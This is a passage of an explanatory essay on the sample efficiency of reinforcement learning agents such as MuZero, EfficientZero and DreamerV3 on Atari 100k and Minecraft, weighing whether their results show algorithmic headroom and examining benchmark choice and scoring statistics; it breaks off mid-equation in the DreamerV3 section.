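# Sample efficiency of model-based reinforcement learning agents as evidence of algorithmic headroom

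## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns which actions to take by trying them and receiving rewards. Its best-known successes needed an enormous amount of practice. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and other board games, played 21 million games in training. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu et al., 2021) estimates that a professional playing five games a day would need 11,500 years to play that many. This is why researchers are interested in sample efficiency, which is how well an agent performs after a given, small number of actions in the real game or task.

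Some agents that learn a predictive model of their environment have been strikingly sample-efficient. Ye and colleagues' EfficientZero passed the human reference score on a set of 26 Atari video games after about two hours of play on each, and DreamerV3 learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human data. Some people read these results as evidence of algorithmic headroom, meaning that better learning methods could replace much of the data and computation that AI now uses. That reading combines several claims, which are easier to separate once the basic terms are clear.

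### Asterix as a learning problem

Asterix, one of the 26 games, is simple enough to show all the parts of an RL problem. The player steers a character around the screen while objects drift in from the sides. Touching most objects earns points, but the player loses one of three lives by touching a lyre. Farama Foundation's *Asterix*, a page in the documentation of the software in which researchers run these games, lists nine possible actions, which are moving in eight directions and doing nothing. The program receives the colour image on the screen, 210 by 160 pixels, but not the rules.

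Play is then a loop in which the agent receives a *state*, picks an *action*, and gets back a *reward* and the next state. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) used the change in game score as the reward. Their agent, the deep Q-network (DQN), was the first deep-learning system to learn control directly from raw images. A single image makes a poor state because it doesn't show which way a lyre is drifting, so they stacked the last four frames into one input. EfficientZero also takes four images as input, spaced out to cover 16 frames of play.

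The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state. To improve the policy, most agents estimate the *value* of a state, which is the total reward they can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. The return from time t is

R(t) = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies a little below 1, and the value is the expected return. Ye and colleagues set γ at about 0.988 per action, so a point that lies 100 actions away counts for roughly 0.30 of a point now. Value is also what makes lyres bad. Touching one takes nothing off the score, but in their training set-up a lost life ends the episode, and all the reward that would have followed goes with it.

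DQN learns a value for each action in each state, written Q(s, a). For the best possible policy these values obey an identity, the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The value of moving up is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next move. DQN starts with a neural network with random weights, and each learning update moves the network's estimate of the left-hand side slightly towards its estimate of the right-hand side. Over many updates, the value of catching an object spreads back to the moves that led to it.

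The agent also has to try actions whose value it does not yet know. DQN did this by choosing some actions at random, reducing the share from 100% to 10% over the first million frames. EfficientZero trains on only 400,000 frames per game. At that point in its own training, DQN was still choosing about 64% of its actions at random.

How an agent uses its experience after collecting it matters just as much. DQN stores every transition (state, action, reward, next state) in a memory and trains on random samples from it, a technique called *experience replay*. Each transition can therefore be used in many updates. Random sampling also breaks up the strong similarity between consecutive transitions and keeps the agent's most recent behavior from determining all of its training data. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that DQN's performance deteriorated severely when its developers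 turned replay off.

### Steps, frames and updates

An *environment step* is one action in the real game. On Atari the agent usually holds each action for four video frames. The Atari 100k benchmark allows 100,000 steps, or 400,000 frames, on each of its 26 games. At 60 frames a second that is an hour and 51 minutes, usually rounded to two hours. The DQN result that Ye and colleagues use for comparison took 200 million frames per game, or around 925 hours. Papers differ in whether they count steps or frames, and a comparison that doesn't convert between them is off by a factor of four.

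The *replay ratio* is the number of learning updates per environment step, and it is the main setting for getting more out of the same experience. Rainbow, a strong descendant of DQN, makes one update for every four steps, a ratio of 0.25, in the standard settings that *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (2020) records. *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay* (2025) reports that ratios of four or more are now common among the best agents. Among the risks of a high ratio, the survey *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025) lists that an agent can overfit its earliest experiences and that its network can gradually lose the capacity to learn anything new.

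Agents with similar replay ratios can also differ enormously in how much computation they use per minute of play. EfficientZero makes 120,000 updates on 100,000 steps, a ratio of 1.2, and the DQN algorithm as Mnih and colleagues wrote it makes one update per step. But each update trains on 256 stored transitions in EfficientZero and 32 in DQN, so EfficientZero draws each transition about 307 times on average and DQN about 32 times. For nearly all of its draws, EfficientZero also runs a new search to recompute what it should have done.

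### With and without a world model

DQN is *model-free*, meaning it learns the value of each action directly from samples of play, without estimating how the game behaves. When a lyre is just to the right of Asterix, a trained model-free agent gives "move right" a low value because similar moves were followed by little reward, not because it predicts the collision.

A *model-based* agent does. It learns a *world model*, a network that takes a state and an action and predicts what follows:

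(predicted next state, predicted reward) = f(state, action)

In Asterix the input might be the current situation plus "move up", and the output the next situation, with Asterix one row higher and the objects a little further along, plus a reward if he has caught something. Feeding the predicted situation back in with another action, step after step, produces an *imagined rollout*, a stretch of play that never happened in the real game. The agent can use these rollouts to plan, by comparing several futures before it moves, or to improve its policy by practising in them as if they were real. EfficientZero plans by running 50 simulations through its world model at each decision and favouring the actions that the search visits most.

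EfficientZero, like its predecessor MuZero, predicts a compressed internal state along with rewards and values, so its model doesn't need to reproduce the screen. The explanatory essay *EfficientZero* illustrates the reason with a self-driving car, whose model would use most of its capacity on clouds and waving branches if it had to predict every pixel.

Intuitively, model-based agents should need less data. Every real step shows how the game moves, whether or not it earned a point, and a world model can apply that information to situations the agent has not met. A model-free agent learns from the same step mostly what it implies about reward. But small errors in a world model's predictions accumulate over a long rollout, and the agent may learn to exploit a mistake in the model, so that a move that works in simulation fails in the game. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) calls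 this problem model bias, and model-free agents avoid it.

The border between model-based and model-free agents is blurred, as Zidan and colleagues also stress. The agent SPR (Self-Predictive Representations) trains its network to predict its own future internal states but never plans or practises with those predictions. It counts as model-free, though it uses a central idea from model-based methods. The essay *EfficientZero* describes the agent of that name as "MuZero plus SPR". Anyone who credits "the model" with a gain therefore has to specify whether that means learning to predict or using the predictions to choose actions.

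### Scoring against a human

Atari games score on wildly different scales, so researchers convert each result into a *human-normalised score*:

(agent score − random score) / (human score − random score)

Human-normalized scores set random play to 0 and the human reference to 1. For Asterix, Ye and colleagues list 210 points for random play, 8,503.3 for the human and 25,557.8 for EfficientZero. EfficientZero scored 25,347.8 points more than random play, and the human scored 8,293.3 more than random play, so EfficientZero's normalized score is 25,347.8 / 8,293.3, or about 3.06.

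That figure is the average of three training runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that determines the chance events in training. The runs scored 2.20, 5.19 and 1.79. All three beat the human, but the second run alone would have made the agent look more than twice as good as either of the others would.

The normalised score has no upper limit, so a very high score in one game can substantially raise the mean across games. In Breakout, where the human reference is 30.5 points, EfficientZero's 414.1 points become a normalised score of 14.3, which adds 0.55 to the mean over all 26 games. Papers therefore also report the median, which one very high score barely affects.

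In the work on DQN, the 1 on the scale was the score of a professional games tester. Ye and colleagues describe the human score as one that players reached after about two hours of getting to know the game, which makes the comparison with 100,000 steps look fair.

### Headroom in data and headroom in computation

Algorithmic headroom is the improvement still available from better learning methods at a fixed amount of data or computation. Write S(m, D, C) for the score that method m reaches with D environment steps and C units of computation. The headroom at a given D and C is then

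best S(m, D, C) over all possible methods − S(best known method, D, C)

Nobody can observe the first term. An agent that beats its predecessors at the same D and C shows that there was headroom before it, but any estimate of how much remains is an extrapolation. A large improvement may mean that progress is easy, or that the easy gains have now been made.

Headroom can be in data or in computation. Headroom in data is the room to score higher with the same number of environment steps, or to reach the same score with fewer. Headroom in computation is the corresponding room for processor time. An agent can use less of one resource by using more of the other, so a gain in one may come partly from greater use of the other.

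Raising the replay ratio is the plainest example. The agent learns more from each step, but *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (2024) notes that the updates have to run one after another, so computing time rises in proportion. Some of EfficientZero's results on Asterix suggest how much this can matter. In the main results, the agent collects 100,000 steps and makes 120,000 updates, the last 20,000 at a lower learning rate and with no new play. In a side experiment with the same amount of play, it stopped at 100,000 updates and averaged 6,218.8 points. That is a normalised score of 0.72, below the human reference of 1, compared with 3.06 in the main results. Given how widely the seeds above vary, luck may explain part of the gap, and scores in most of the other games in the side experiment changed far less.

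An agent can also use more samples to reduce computation. Mnih and colleagues had DQN choose an action only every few frames because running the game forward takes much less computation than running the network, so the agent could play several times more games in about the same time. This is sensible when the game is a fast simulator, but a bad choice for a robot whose joints wear out with use.

Using less data does not always make training slower. In simulated control tasks, *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* compared a network of 5 million parameters (adjustable weights) at a replay ratio of 1 with a network of 1 million at a ratio of 15. The larger network scored higher and trained five times faster in real time, because a processor can do the work within one large update in parallel. EfficientZero trains on a game in seven hours with four graphics processors, whereas MuZero needed 12 hours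 with 64 of Google's specialised chips. But EfficientZero's 28 processor-hours cover only two hours of play, which is a lot of computation per minute of experience. The comparison that matters depends on which resource is scarce.

### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the case for headroom from these agents runs roughly as follows.

1. Some agents now match humans in how much data they need.
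2. The gain over earlier agents came from better learning methods.
3. The learned world model is what produced the gain.
4. The gain carries over from games to general tasks.
5. Therefore better learning methods could replace much of the data and computation that AI now uses.

The conclusion depends on some of the four more than others. If the world model contributed little, there could still be plenty of headroom, though not the kind that believers in world models have in mind. But if the gain came from extra computation, the argument would lose its main support, because the conclusion is that computation can be saved too.

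Whether agents match human data use depends partly on their scores at a fixed budget, measured over enough seeds that one lucky run cannot decide the result. It also depends on the human players, so useful evidence would include how many set the reference, how practised they were, how fast their scores rose over the two hours, and what they knew beforehand. EfficientZero starts from random weights, while a human, as the essay *EfficientZero* points out, arrives with years of experience of the world and of other games. The choice of games matters too. The essay notes that Atari 100k leaves out games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where the first reward is very hard to find.

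Crediting a gain in sample efficiency to better methods requires ruling out other changes made at the same time, chiefly in the number of updates, the size of the network and the care taken in tuning. The most informative comparison gives an older agent the same computation and tuning effort as the new one and measures the remaining difference. Records of total processor time also help, as do measurements over several years, which can show whether the data needed for a given score fell faster than the computation rose.

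The natural way to test the world model is an *ablation*, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see how much it contributed. It matters which part is removed, because an agent can lose its planning and keep its predictive training, or the reverse. Comparisons with model-free agents at a matched replay ratio are also relevant, as is theory, which can show under what conditions any learner with a model must need fewer samples than one without.

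The claim that the gain carries over has two meanings, which need different tests. It can mean that the same learning method stays efficient when trained afresh on a longer or messier task, which is where the Minecraft runs are relevant. Or it can mean *transfer*, where an agent uses what it learned on some tasks to do better or learn faster on others. Two hours of Asterix cannot show much about transfer, and a high score may not even show that the agent has learned to react to the screen. The original Atari games are entirely deterministic, so an agent can do very well by memorising a sequence of moves, as Farama Foundation's *Environments* warns. Newer versions of the software guard against this with "sticky actions", which repeat the previous action a quarter of the time whatever the agent chooses. A score with sticky actions on is better evidence that the agent has learned to react to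 the game, but only tests on levels, rules or tasks absent from training can show whether that skill transfers.

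## Benchmark runs on Atari: MuZero and EfficientZero

EfficientZero is a modified version of MuZero, an agent that DeepMind built for a different purpose. AlphaZero had mastered board games by looking ahead through possible moves, but it needed a perfect simulator of the rules, which an agent that sees only an Atari screen doesn't have. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) replaced the simulator with a learned model and trained the same algorithm on Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari games.

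### MuZero's three functions

MuZero consists of three connected networks that train together:

representation: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t)

dynamics: r^k, s^k = g(s^(k−1), a^k)

prediction: p^k, v^k = f(s^k)

Here o is an observation, a an action, r a predicted reward, s a hidden state, p a policy and v a value. A superscript gives the number of imagined steps, so s³ is the hidden state three imagined steps ahead.

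In Atari games such as Asterix, the representation function h turns the last 32 frames and the 32 actions that led to them into a compact block of numbers. The input includes the actions because they don't always have a visible effect on the screen. The dynamics function g takes this block and a possible action, such as "move up", and returns the predicted points from that move and a new block for the situation after it. The prediction function f takes any block, whether it came from real screens or an imagined move, and returns a probability for each possible action and an estimate of future reward.

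The numbers in MuZero's hidden state have no assigned meaning, so none of them has to represent, for example, the position of a lyre. MuZero can learn any encoding that lets it predict rewards, values and policies accurately.

### Search over hidden states

MuZero uses h, g and f to plan with Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of imagined futures one node at a time and runs most simulations through the branches that look good. This avoids trying every sequence of moves, since nine actions over five moves already make 59,049 sequences. MuZero runs 50 simulations for each move on Atari and 800 in the board games.

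Each simulation begins at the current state and walks down the tree. At every node it picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average return that earlier simulations found after this action, rescaled to between 0 and 1. P is the probability that f initially gave the action. N(s) is the number of visits to all actions at the node, and N(s, a) is the number of visits to this one. The factor c grows very slowly with the number of visits and stays at about 1.25 in a search of 50 simulations.

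Suppose 16 simulations have passed through the current state of an Asterix game, nine of them starting with "move up" and one with "move left". Q is 0.6 for up and 0.5 for left, and P is 0.5 for up and 0.3 for left. Up scores 0.6 + 1.25 × 0.5 × 4/10 = 0.85, and left scores 0.5 + 1.25 × 0.3 × 4/2 = 1.25. The next simulation goes left, even though up has the higher Q, because one visit is little evidence. As an action gets more visits, the second term shrinks and its score depends mostly on Q.

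When the walk reaches an action that no simulation has tried, MuZero calls g once to get the reward and the new hidden state, calls f once to get that state's policy and value, and adds the new node to the tree. It then goes back up the path and updates each action's Q with the sum of the discounted predicted rewards from that action onward and the discounted value of the new node.

After the last simulation, MuZero samples its real move with probabilities that depend on how often the search visited each action, and it favours the most-visited actions more strongly as training goes on. Because the search evaluates the consequences of actions, its visit counts usually give a better policy than the one f started with. MuZero therefore also trains on these counts.

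### How MuZero trains

MuZero stores its games and later draws short stretches of them for training. It runs h on the screens at the start of a stretch and then feeds g the five actions that the agent really took, so that the imagined path and the recorded one cover the same moves. At each step it compares its three predictions with three targets:

loss = Σ [ L(u, r) + L(z, v) + L(π, p) ] + c′·‖θ‖²

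The sum runs over the steps of the stretch. The reward target u is what the game paid out. The policy target π is the share of visits that the search gave each action at that moment. The last term penalises large network weights θ. The value target z uses ten real rewards and then an estimate:

z_t = u_(t+1) + γ·u_(t+2) + … + γ⁹·u_(t+10) + γ¹⁰·ν_(t+10)

where ν is the value that the search found for the position ten steps on. A better network makes the search better, and a better search makes the targets better, which is how the agent improves without a teacher.

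This loss does not compare the hidden state that g predicts with the one that h would compute from the next real screen, so g learns about lyres and their movements only through rewards, values and policies. EfficientZero's largest change addresses this gap, which matters little when the agent's playing time is unlimited.

The main version of MuZero used 20 billion frames per game, or about ten and a half years of continuous play at normal speed. Over the 57 games it reached a median human-normalised score of 20.4 (2,041%) and a mean of 50.0 (4,999%). The best earlier agent, the model-free R2D2, had reached 19.2 and 40.2 on 37.5 billion frames. In Go, chess and shogi, MuZero matched AlphaZero without being given the rules. Because Atari games are deterministic, Schrittwieser and colleagues started each test with a random number of "do nothing" actions, up to 30, before the agent took control.

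MuZero exceeded the human reference score in 51 of the 57 games. The exceptions were Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Private Eye, Skiing, Solaris and Venture. In Montezuma's Revenge it averaged 0 points, compared with 4,753 for the human. If an agent never finds a reward, all its reward targets are zero and its search has no reward signal to distinguish one path from another, so even 20 billion frames may not help.

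### Reanalyze

Schrittwieser and colleagues also built MuZero Reanalyze, a version designed to be more sample-efficient. MuZero stores search results with each game, and these become outdated as the network improves. Reanalyze reruns the search on old positions with the latest network and uses the fresh policy as the target in 80% of its updates. Its value target uses five real rewards instead of ten, followed by a value estimate from a recent copy of the network. It also gives the value loss a quarter of its normal weight, to keep the value function from overfitting reused data.

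| | MuZero | MuZero Reanalyze |
|---|---|---|
| Frames per game | 20 billion | 200 million |
| Training samples drawn per recorded state | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Learning updates | 1 million | 1 million |
| Median human-normalised score, 57 games | 20.4 | 7.3 |
| Mean human-normalised score, 57 games | 50.0 | 21.7 |

MuZero Reanalyze used 1% of the frames that standard MuZero used and kept 36% of its median score and 43% of its mean. Rainbow and LASER, two model-free agents also trained on 200 million frames, did much worse, with median human-normalized scores of 2.3 and 4.3. Reanalyze needed fewer frames because it got more training out of each recorded state, which required extra searches on old positions. It did not train for longer, since both versions made a million updates in 12 hours. Standard MuZero had little need to reuse its data, as it drew a training sample from only about one state in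 ten.

Still, 200 million frames is as much play as DQN had, and more than any human needs to learn an Atari game. In 2019, researchers did not yet know whether this kind of agent could learn from as little play as a human does, and a separate group had just proposed a limit on play to test this.

### The Atari 100k benchmark

In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019) observed that people learn Atari games in minutes, perhaps because they can predict what their actions will do. They limited their agent, SimPLe (Simulated Policy Learning), to about 100,000 environment steps per game, and other researchers adopted the limit and the list of games as the Atari 100k benchmark.

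Unlike MuZero, SimPLe trains an ordinary model-free algorithm inside its world model, which predicts the next screen, pixel by pixel, and the reward. In each of 15 rounds, the agent plays 6,400 real steps, updates the model on everything recorded so far, and then practises in the model. With a first batch of random play, this comes to 102,400 real steps, or 114 minutes of game time. The agent also practises for 15.2 million imagined steps, nearly 150 for each real one. Errors build up as the model predicts from its own predictions, so SimPLe usually restarts from a randomly chosen real screen after 50 imagined steps.

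SimPLe's results were strong for the time but well below human level. On the final list of 26 games, its human-normalised score had a mean of 0.443 and a median of 0.144, and it beat the human reference only in Crazy Climber and Krull. It did almost as well with 50,000 steps as with 100,000. A standard model-free agent had caught up by 500,000 steps, so SimPLe's advantage was limited to very small amounts of data. Within a few months, other researchers had tuned Rainbow to match SimPLe at 100,000 steps, which made it doubtful that the advantage came from the model.

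The choice of the 26 games affects every later result, because some agent had already made progress on each of them by 2019. Kaiser and colleagues wanted games that existing model-free agents could solve, and for the final evaluation they kept those in which either SimPLe or Rainbow did better than chance with 100,000 steps, or two hours of play. Schrittwieser and colleagues list SimPLe scores for 36 games. In nine of the ten that are missing from the benchmark, including Asteroids, Gravitar and Ice Hockey, SimPLe's normalised score is about 0.05 or lower.

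*Mixtures of Experts Unlock Parameter Scaling for Deep RL* (2024) lists the 26 Atari 100k games alongside another common selection of 20, which includes three games missing from Atari 100k: Montezuma's Revenge, Gravitar and Venture. Of the six games in which MuZero still scored below the human baseline after 20 billion frames, Atari 100k includes only Private Eye. An average over these 26 games overstates how well an agent would do in two hours of play on an Atari game picked at random. The selection was still sensible for comparing agents at a very small budget, because a game on which every agent scores zero is useless for that purpose.

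### EfficientZero's three changes

When Ye and colleagues ran their own implementation of MuZero Reanalyze on Atari 100k, it reached a mean human-normalized score of 0.562 and a median of 0.227. This beat SimPLe but trailed SPR, the best model-free agent at the time, which scored 0.704 and 0.415. They traced the weak result to three problems and changed one part of MuZero to address each.

The first problem is the gap in MuZero's loss. Rewards are single numbers, and in many games most of them are zero. The value targets are noisy, since they depend on the network's own estimates. Two hours of play produce too little of either to teach g how a game works. But every real step also produces the next screen, and from that screen h can compute what the next hidden state should have been. Ye and colleagues add a *self-supervised consistency loss*, meaning one whose target comes from the recorded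 screens and needs no reward:

ŝ_(t+1) = g(s_t, a_t), s_(t+1) = h(o_(t+1))

L_consistency = −cos( P₂(P₁(ŝ_(t+1))), stop[ P₁(s_(t+1)) ] )

The cosine measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, so the loss is lowest when the prediction and the real state agree. P₁ and P₂ are small extra networks that transform both states before the comparison. "Stop" means that the update treats the real state as fixed, so training moves the prediction towards the real state and not the reverse. The comparison covers five imagined steps in a row, and the loss has twice the weight of the policy loss. EfficientZero's hidden state has 64 planes of 6 by 6 numbers, so each step now supplies 2,304 target values for g, where the reward supplied one. SPR had used nearly the same loss, but EfficientZero also searches with the model that the loss improves.

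The second problem is the timing of rewards. Ye and colleagues use a rally in Pong as their example. When the ball is on its way and the paddle stays put, anybody can see that the player will lose the point, but hardly anybody could name the exact frame in which it happens. A model that predicts rewards step by step has to do just that, and its errors add up as the search goes deeper. The search doesn't need to know the frame, however. It uses rewards only through their sum:

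Q(s_t, a) = Σ_(i=0 to k−1) γ^i · r_(t+i) + γ^k · v_(t+k)

Ye and colleagues call the first part, the sum of discounted rewards up to step k, the *value prefix*, and EfficientZero predicts that sum directly. A recurrent network processes the imagined states in order and outputs the running total at each step. It also receives a training signal at each step, because the actual total can be computed from the recorded game. If the point comes one frame earlier or later than the model predicted, the sum over the whole stretch is almost the same.

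The third problem is old data. With only 100,000 steps, the agent must go on training on games it played when it was still bad. MuZero's value target takes several real rewards from such a game, and these show how well the old policy did. In the lyre-filled early games of an Asterix run, they make promising positions look worse than they now are. Reanalyze renews the search but keeps the old rewards. EfficientZero uses fewer of them the older the game is, and fills in the rest with a new search:

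z_t = Σ_(i=0 to l−1) γ^i · u_(t+i) + γ^l · ν_(t+l)

Here u is again a real reward, and ν is the value that a fresh search with a recent network finds l steps on. The number of real rewards is

l = 5 − ⌊ age / 30,000 ⌋, but never less than 1

with age counted in learning updates since the agent recorded the position. A position from update 10,000 that comes up for training at update 75,000 has an age of 65,000, so l is 3. The target then contains three rewards from the old game, and the current agent estimates everything after them. Ye and colleagues present this as a compromise. Real rewards from an old game are true but out of date, while imagined ones are up to date but subject to model bias.

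EfficientZero also makes several smaller changes. Its networks are much smaller than MuZero's, with one block of layers in g instead of 16, because Ye and colleagues found that a small amount of data needs little capacity. It renews the policy target for 99% of its training data, against 80% in Reanalyze. It also gives higher value estimates to actions the search has not tried and less weight to tiny differences in value. The MuZero baseline shared EfficientZero's hyperparameters, so the increase from 0.562 to the final score is a fairer measure of the changes than a comparison with published agents. The controlled experiments address how much each change contributed.

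### The headline score

Over the 26 games, EfficientZero reached a mean human-normalised score of 1.943 and a median of 1.090. It beat the human reference in 14 games. No earlier agent had exceeded the human average on this benchmark.

The preprint gives two versions of the mean and median scores. Its abstract and score table give 1.943 and 1.090, while its discussion of the results gives 1.904 and 1.160, as does the abstract of the version that Ye and colleagues published at NeurIPS. The scores for the individual games reproduce the first pair, so it is the better one to use. The main table also has a smaller error for Q\*bert, listing 13,781.9 points where the three runs in the appendix average 14,448.5, but correcting it would move the median only to about 1.12. The choice of pair hardly matters for the argument, because both put the agent's mean at almost twice the human score and its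 median slightly above it.

The differences among the 26 games are more important. The table below compares EfficientZero's scores in ten of them with those of the standard MuZero, which trained on 50,000 times as many frames.

| Game | EfficientZero, 400,000 frames | MuZero, 20 billion frames |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 14.3 | 30.0 |
| Demon Attack | 7.1 | 79.1 |
| Boxing | 4.4 | 8.3 |
| Pong | 1.16 | 1.18 |
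| Q\*bert | 1.02 | 5.4 |
| Freeway | 0.74 | 1.12 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.15 | 36.6 |
| Alien | 0.08 | 107.5 |
| Seaquest | 0.02 | 23.8 |
| Private Eye | 0.001 | 0.22 |

EfficientZero's mean human-normalised score falls from 1.943 to about 1.45 without Breakout. Breakout, Demon Attack, Boxing and Krull together account for 59% of the sum of its normalised scores. EfficientZero scored 1,100 points in Seaquest, where the human scored 42,055, and about 97 in Private Eye, where the human scored 69,571. Its normalised score is below 0.1 in six of the 26 games.

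These failures are of two sorts. With far more data, MuZero scored many times higher than the human in Alien, Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, so this family of agents can learn to play those games well, but EfficientZero didn't do so in two hours of play. In Private Eye, by contrast, MuZero reached only 22% of the human score even after 20 billion frames. Alien therefore suggests more headroom in data than Private Eye does, though MuZero's result can't show that any method would learn to play that well in 100,000 steps.

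On Freeway, all three EfficientZero runs and the MuZero baseline scored exactly 21.8. Such agreement between independent results suggests that the agents settled on the same simple routine, so their human-normalized score of 0.74 may be a poor measure of how well they had learned the game.

### Interquartile means and confidence intervals

A single game can raise the mean by half a point, so the mean should be reported with another statistic. This has usually been the median, but the median has faults too. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) showed them on Atari 100k in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They trained five well-known agents 100 times on each of the 26 games, then randomly sampled small groups of runs to see what a typical paper, with three, five or ten runs, might have reported.

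The medians varied widely from group to group. They were also biased, so even the average of many small experiments was off. For SPR, the median from five runs was 0.03 higher than from 100 runs, a difference of more than a third of SPR's lead over DrQ, another agent in the study. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that a trustworthy median on Atari 100k takes 50 to 100 runs per game, which almost nobody can afford.

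EfficientZero's scores come from three runs per game and have the same problem. Ye and colleagues list all 78 results. Grouping the first runs of every game, then the second runs, then the third, gives means over games of 1.92, 1.99 and 1.92, and medians of 1.16, 0.91 and 1.09. The mean is steady because the scores on Breakout and Demon Attack are very high every time, but the median falls below the human reference in the second set. Up'n Down and Q\*bert cause most of the variation in the median. The second run of Up'n Down scored 8,096 points, while the other two scored more than 20,000, and the three runs of Q\*bert lie just above or just below the human reference. A median over 26 games depends on the two in the middle, which here are Q\*bert and Pong.

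Agarwal and colleagues recommend the *interquartile mean* instead. It pools the scores of all runs on all games, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. One extreme game can't dominate it, and it uses half of the data, whereas the median uses only one or two values. EfficientZero's interquartile mean, calculated from the 78 results that Ye and colleagues list, is about 1.02. The agent's typical result is about equal to the human reference, and the mean of 1.943 reflects the few games in which it is far better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) also uses the interquartile mean as its main measure because a few unusually high runs can inflate the ordinary mean.

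Agarwal and colleagues also recommend reporting a 95% confidence interval, computed with a stratified bootstrap. For each game separately, a program draws runs at random from those available, with replacement, until it has as many as before. It then computes the interquartile mean across all the games and repeats the process many times. The interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. Two agents whose intervals overlap heavily may differ only by luck. Ye and colleagues ran this analysis with Agarwal and colleagues' software and found EfficientZero clearly ahead of its rivals. Agarwal and colleagues caution, though, that intervals based on three runs are too narrow, so the uncertainty about EfficientZero is somewhat larger than reported. This doesn't affect its large lead over the agents of 2021, but it does matter for its much smaller lead over the human, at 1.02.

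The optimality gap is the most informative of the reported measures for someone who cares mainly about reaching human level. It is the average amount by which runs fall short of the human score of 1, with no credit for exceeding it. EfficientZero's gap is about 0.37, so its average score would be about 0.63 if every superhuman score counted as exactly 1. Of the 78 runs, 40 beat the human score, and 16 scored less than a tenth of the way from random play to the human score.

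The test procedure can distort a comparison as much as the choice of average. Most researchers report an agent's score at the end of training, but some have reported its best score from any test during training, which favors lucky results. Agarwal and colleagues found that CURL, one of the five agents, had looked better than a rival called DER largely because CURL's score was reported the second way. When they scored DER by the same rule, it came out far above CURL. On Atari 100k, the difference between the two rules was larger than the real difference between the agents.

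### EfficientZero V2

Three years later, *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) aimed for a single agent that was sample-efficient both in video games and in simulated robot control, where actions are continuous quantities such as the force on a joint. The first EfficientZero could handle such tasks only by limiting each quantity to five settings. The number of combinations multiplies with every joint, so Ye and colleagues tested it on just three simple tasks, with good results.

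At the current state, EfficientZero V2 samples some candidate actions from its policy and others from a flattened version of the policy, which gives unlikely actions a better chance. It then searches over these candidates with Sequential Halving, which divides the simulations among them and drops the weaker half in each round. If the Q estimates are correct, the chosen action is at least as good on average as one drawn from the policy, which makes the search worth learning from.

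The second change goes further with old data. Wang and colleagues point out that the original correction still relies on rewards that an outdated policy earned. Their *search-based value estimation* drops these rewards. It runs a new search from the stored position with the current model and policy, and takes as its target the average of the estimates from all N simulations:

V(s₀) = (1/N) · Σ_n V_n(s₀)

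Each V_n is the sum of the imagined rewards along one simulation's path and the predicted value at its end. The search already runs to update the policy target, so the new value target requires no extra search. But this target depends entirely on the learned model, a risk that led Ye and colleagues to keep some real rewards. Wang and colleagues suspect that DreamerV3, which trains on imagined sequences of 15 steps, may be accumulating too much model error.

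The EfficientZero V2 paper reports that its agent did better than DreamerV3 on 50 of 66 tasks, with budgets between 50,000 and 200,000 steps. The tasks include Atari 100k and two sets of control problems, one with images as input and one with direct measurements such as joint positions. The paper's summary chart sets the score of the best previous agent in each domain to 1, and EfficientZero V2 exceeds or closely matches that score in every domain.

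These results support the view that the design works beyond Atari, but they are weaker evidence of how much the Atari record has improved. A count of tasks won gives narrow and large wins equal weight, and scores scaled to the previous best agent do not show the distance to the human reference. The 50 wins also include control tasks, which have no human score in Atari terms, so the count cannot be compared with EfficientZero's 1.943 or 1.02. To be included in the same ranking, an agent would need an interquartile mean over the same 26 games, from several runs, with end-of-training scores and the same rules about lost lives and random starts. Without those, a later agent's higher average may reflect a change in method, test procedure or luck.

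## Long runs in Minecraft: DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4

Atari 100k gives an agent two hours on each game, and earlier agents had already made progress on those games. DreamerV3, one of EfficientZero V2's competitors, is better known for a run about 700 times as long in Minecraft, where rewards are rare. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) reports that DreamerV3 learned to find diamonds without any recordings of human play, using the same learning settings as across more than 150 tasks. *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, in April 2025. The result is the best-known evidence that model-based agents also work on a long task in an open world.

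MuZero and EfficientZero search through imagined futures before each move. DreamerV3 instead trains a policy inside its world model, as SimPLe does, and then plays with that policy without searching. Its policy trains on compact internal states rather than the predicted screens SimPLe used.

### A world model with a memory

DreamerV3 has three parts, which learn at the same time from stored play: the world model, a *critic* that estimates values and an *actor* that serves as the policy. The core of the world model is a recurrent state-space model (RSSM):

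memory: h_t = f(h_(t−1), z_(t−1), a_(t−1))

encoder: z_t drawn from q(z_t | h_t, x_t)

dynamics predictor: ẑ_t drawn from p(ẑ_t | h_t)

Here x is what the agent observes and a is its action. The memory h summarises everything up to now, and z is a set of discrete codes that describe the present moment. The encoder uses x to choose the codes, while the dynamics predictor has to predict them from h alone. If the agent has been hitting a tree trunk, h records the blows, so the predictor can give a high probability to codes for a trunk with a piece missing. It outputs probabilities because h doesn't contain enough information to predict everything, such as what lies behind the next block of stone.

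Other networks take h and z and predict the reward, whether the episode continues, and the observation x. Predicting x, which MuZero does not do, forces DreamerV3's codes to hold enough information to reconstruct the screen.

The world model trains on three losses:

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 · L_rep

L_pred = −ln p(x_t | h_t, z_t) − ln p(r_t | h_t, z_t) − ln p(c_t | h_t, z_t)

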